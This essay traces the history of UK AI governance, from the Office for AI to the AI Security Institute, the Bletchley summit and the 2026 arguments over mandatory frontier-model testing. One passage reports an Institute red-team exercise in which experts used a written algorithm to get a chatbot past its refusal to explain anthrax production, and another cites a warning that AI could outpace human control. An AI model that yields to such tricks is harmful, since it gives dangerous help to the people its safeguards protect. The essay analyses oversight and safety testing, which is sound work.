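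The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published Labour's reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), that January. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would consult on it shortly. But this legislation was the promised rules for developers, which would not have given an education or equality regulator any new power. Ministers offered existing regulators support with guidance, partly through a new Regulatory Innovation Office.

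The consultation was repeatedly delayed. In June 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government hoped to launch it before the end of the year (Hansard, 2025). In January 2026 a minister declined to "speculate on any further legislation" and told peers that the government was still working with regulators on their capabilities (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). This was about three and a half years after the Turing study.

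### Institutions that ministers could dissolve

Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a later study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared AI with medicines, financial services and the control of carbon emissions. Their first lesson was that regulation needs independent institutions with enough money and "statutory backing" to work over the long term. They thought Britain could build on the central functions, the AI Safety Institute and existing data protection and equality law, but that regulators and the bodies supporting them needed new powers and a basis in law. They also pointed out that the older regimes had developed gradually in response to harm, so a government could set up an AI regime before it knew every risk and revise it later.

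They were criticising government policy, but the Office's history supports their criticism. Parliament had given no legal footing to the Office, its delivery group or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, so ministers could close, rename or absorb them without a vote. Being part of a large department gave little more security. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT, which had taken over the Office's work. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall runs, criticised the break-up, though its criticism concerned the department, not the Office.

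## Did the Office prepare the UK for frontier AI?

The sector-led approach regulates AI at the point of use, which works poorly for frontier AI. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains one general-purpose model, and thousands of organisations build products on it. A flaw in that model can reach hospitals, banks and employers at once, and no sector regulator oversees the company that trained it.

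The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to the white paper consultation, illustrated the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The foreign company had trained the model on biased employment records, so the tool rejects a well-qualified candidate. If she claims discrimination, the accountancy firm will usually be liable, occasionally the supplier, but rarely the foreign company. In 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers still had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems.

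Existing regulators have some power over developers. The CMA, for example, reviewed the market for foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and others then adapt. But each regulator can act only within its own remit, and ministers accepted that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any regulator's remit.

The policy researcher Oliver Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, compares AI regulation to car safety. Governments regulate how people drive, and they also require every car to have certain features, such as seatbelts. If ministers want models to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, they can ask a handful of developers once or ask thousands of businesses that cannot change the model. Some dangers also arise outside regulated products. A financial regulator can tell banks to strengthen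 their defences, but only the developer can stop its model from helping a criminal to hack them.

### Did the Office see frontier AI coming?

In June 2023 two former party leaders, Labour's Tony Blair and the Conservatives' William Hague, accused the government of failing to prepare the UK for frontier AI. In *A New National Purpose*, a report for the Tony Blair Institute think tank, they wrote that official advisers did not pick up on transformers or large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines (Blair and Hague, 2023). Google researchers had introduced transformers, the type of neural network behind those language models, in 2017.

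Blair and Hague mainly blamed the government's sources of advice. They thought ministers relied on senior academics when most of the expertise was in technology companies. They wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council and move the Alan Turing Institute's AI funding to a new national laboratory. They wanted to give the Office more to do, and did not blame it by name. It would hire specialists in fields from computer science to crisis response, work through possible futures with every department, and poll a panel of outside experts. Some staff would work only on this long-term planning, so that daily business could not displace it.

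The charge is only partly fair to the Office. Blair and Hague thought the government's latest AI strategy had little or nothing on language models or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical system that could match people at most kinds of work. They overstated their case on AGI, because the government included a passage on it in the National AI Strategy of 2021 and promised there to take the long-term risk seriously. Ministers also promised to set up horizon scanning on AI safety within six months, and later to work with national security officials and researchers on catastrophic risks.

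Blair and Hague were closer to the truth about language models. The strategy had no specific plan for them, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 more than a year earlier. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, finds that the strategy's regulatory focus was still on problems such as bias, transparency and jobs, and that it left future work on severe dangers to a section at the end.

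In July 2022 the Office and its parent departments asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". That was reasonable advice for a medical devices regulator, for example, but it left open who would deal with the hypothetical risks. ChatGPT appeared four months later. In the March 2023 white paper, ministers discussed foundation models directly but called specific regulatory action on them premature. There was a case for waiting, because ministers knew little about what the models could do and might have written the wrong rules. But they were relying on the central functions to monitor the technology, and in February 2024 they were still saying they had started to develop those functions.

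Few people in Westminster had done better. As Ritchie and colleagues recount, the Lords AI committee considered superintelligence in 2018 and judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane". By August 2023 the Commons science committee was warning that policy risked falling behind the technology. The Office had at least helped to put extreme risks into a national strategy in 2021. But officials and ministers then took little visible action on those risks, and there was a similar lack of follow-through on the strategy's aims for the public sector.

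### Why ministers built new bodies

New organisations did most of the preparation in 2023. In April the government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, inspired by the Covid vaccine taskforce. It was first meant to build British capability in foundation models and encourage their safe use across the economy. Its focus changed in June, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair with a brief centred on safety research. It had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November.

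Sunak also decided that summer to hold an international summit on AI safety. One of his two representatives for it, the investor Matt Clifford, explained the timing to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4. Clifford expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024, and even the developers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

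The summit took place at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to commission a scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group then made a voluntary agreement in which nine developers said they would let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release.

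Clifford gave two reasons why companies could not do this testing alone. They lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that governments hold. Competition would also now push them to release their models sooner. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no serious rival at the time.

The organisers never meant to include China in the testing agreement. Clifford reasoned that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. That argument is much less convincing now. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers were releasing more and more open-weight models, which anyone can download and are hard to control after release. It thought foreign systems could become widely embedded in the British economy.

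No known document shows that the Office had a leading role in the Taskforce, the summit or the Institute. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the Science Secretary, not to the Office. Emran Mian, the civil servant who gave evidence beside Clifford, was a director general at DSIT, two grades above the post that ministers created in 2018 to run the Office. The Office was also part of DSIT, so its staff may well have supplied advice and briefing.

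The Office was a small unit that wrote policy, and as it stood it probably could not have tested frontier models. Testing them takes researchers who know how to build and attack such systems, a lot of computing power, and access to classified information about weapons. Ministers could have expanded the Office, but they chose an organisation with a chair from outside government and direct access to the prime minister.

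Blair and Hague recommended much the same division of work. They thought existing institutions were failing on AI, and they wanted the Taskforce to recruit its own team and work outside normal Whitehall processes while the Office concentrated on foresight. On this evidence, ministers mainly wanted a different kind of organisation, and they did not publicly blame the Office. But they would have had less need of a new body if the Office had recruited technical staff after 2021.

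### Too slow, then too narrow?

Ministers also changed their position on regulation considerably in the eleven months after the white paper. In their February 2024 consultation response, they accepted that every country would eventually need some binding rules on AI. They would aim any British rules at the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which officials could identify by the computing power used to train them and by tests for dangerous capabilities.

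According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers would consider a law only if they doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures properly, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also need to be confident that the law would reduce risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition. They promised an update by the end of 2024. The general election came first, and Labour has not delivered the binding rules it promised in that campaign.

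The Office presumably helped to prepare the response, so it can share some credit for the clearest official account of where the sector-led model fell short. But the response came nearly a year after the white paper in which ministers had said it was too early to act.

Four days before the response, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee made almost the opposite criticism to Blair and Hague's. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) concluded that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted ministers to pay more attention to the technology's benefits, to competition and copyright, and to more immediate dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse imagery. It thought an AI catastrophe unlikely within three years but did not rule one out. The Office had little visible part in the post-Bletchley policy that the committee was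 judging.

The spending figures support the peers, since ministers gave the Taskforce ten times what they later offered all the regulators combined. Clifford's evidence to MPs is a partial defence. He said the government counted bias and discrimination as safety risks, and that the summit had sessions on them as well as on terrorism and loss of control. But the testing agreement covered only the most extreme risks.

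The two criticisms are compatible. Ministers did little about frontier AI until 2023 and then gave it most of their attention, while the regulators who dealt with everyday uses waited for money. The Lords committee still wanted ministers to act on frontier AI. It called for mandatory safety tests on the highest-risk models and thought it naive to rely on promises from a few companies.

### The Institute in 2026

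The AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has become Britain's best-known contribution to AI governance. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one of its tests, in which four experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm they had written to trick it. The institute's staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google.

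Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They count similar organisations in ten other countries, many of which had British help.

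All this depends on the companies' goodwill, because the Institute has no legal power to make them share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of this power among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, and noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access or the disclosure of incidents. Ritchie compares the Institute to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or fire exits. A company can still release a model that the Institute thinks is unsafe.

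He also doubts that the goodwill will last. Companies now get a useful free service from the Institute. But as models become more dangerous, the Institute's findings could expose companies to negligence claims, because a company that has been warned can no longer claim it did not know of the risk.

Several researchers have therefore proposed a regulator for frontier AI alongside the existing sector regulators. Ritchie and colleagues suggested in 2025 that it should be flexible and work from broad principles. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute considered the AI Security Institute's technical work world-class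 but disconnected from any regulatory action. These criticisms concern government policy since 2023 rather than the Office.

One objection is that companies might tell the AI Security Institute less if a regulator could use the information against them. Ritchie takes this seriously and would keep the regulator and the Institute separate, with strict limits on what they share. He points out that the Institute already keeps companies' secrets from the CMA and Ofcom. Regulating companies based in the United States and China is also hard for Britain, though it could set conditions for selling their models in the UK.

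The government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation, even as its own experts have become more worried. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told MPs about a letter in which the Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Institute saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, nearly six years after the Lords Liaison Committee asked for one.

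On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on mandatory testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. His position is hard to reconcile with the government's own cyber security bill if Smith is right that a new clause would let ministers test AI companies' systems.

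Events earlier in the year also weaken Reynolds's argument. In June 2026, according to the University of Surrey, the US government told Anthropic it needed a licence to offer its two most advanced models to any foreign user. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, and users in allied countries had no access until Washington lifted the controls on 1 July. Days later, researchers told MPs that Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems, as the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports. A British testing law might still make companies slower to launch in Britain, but the country lost access in June without one.
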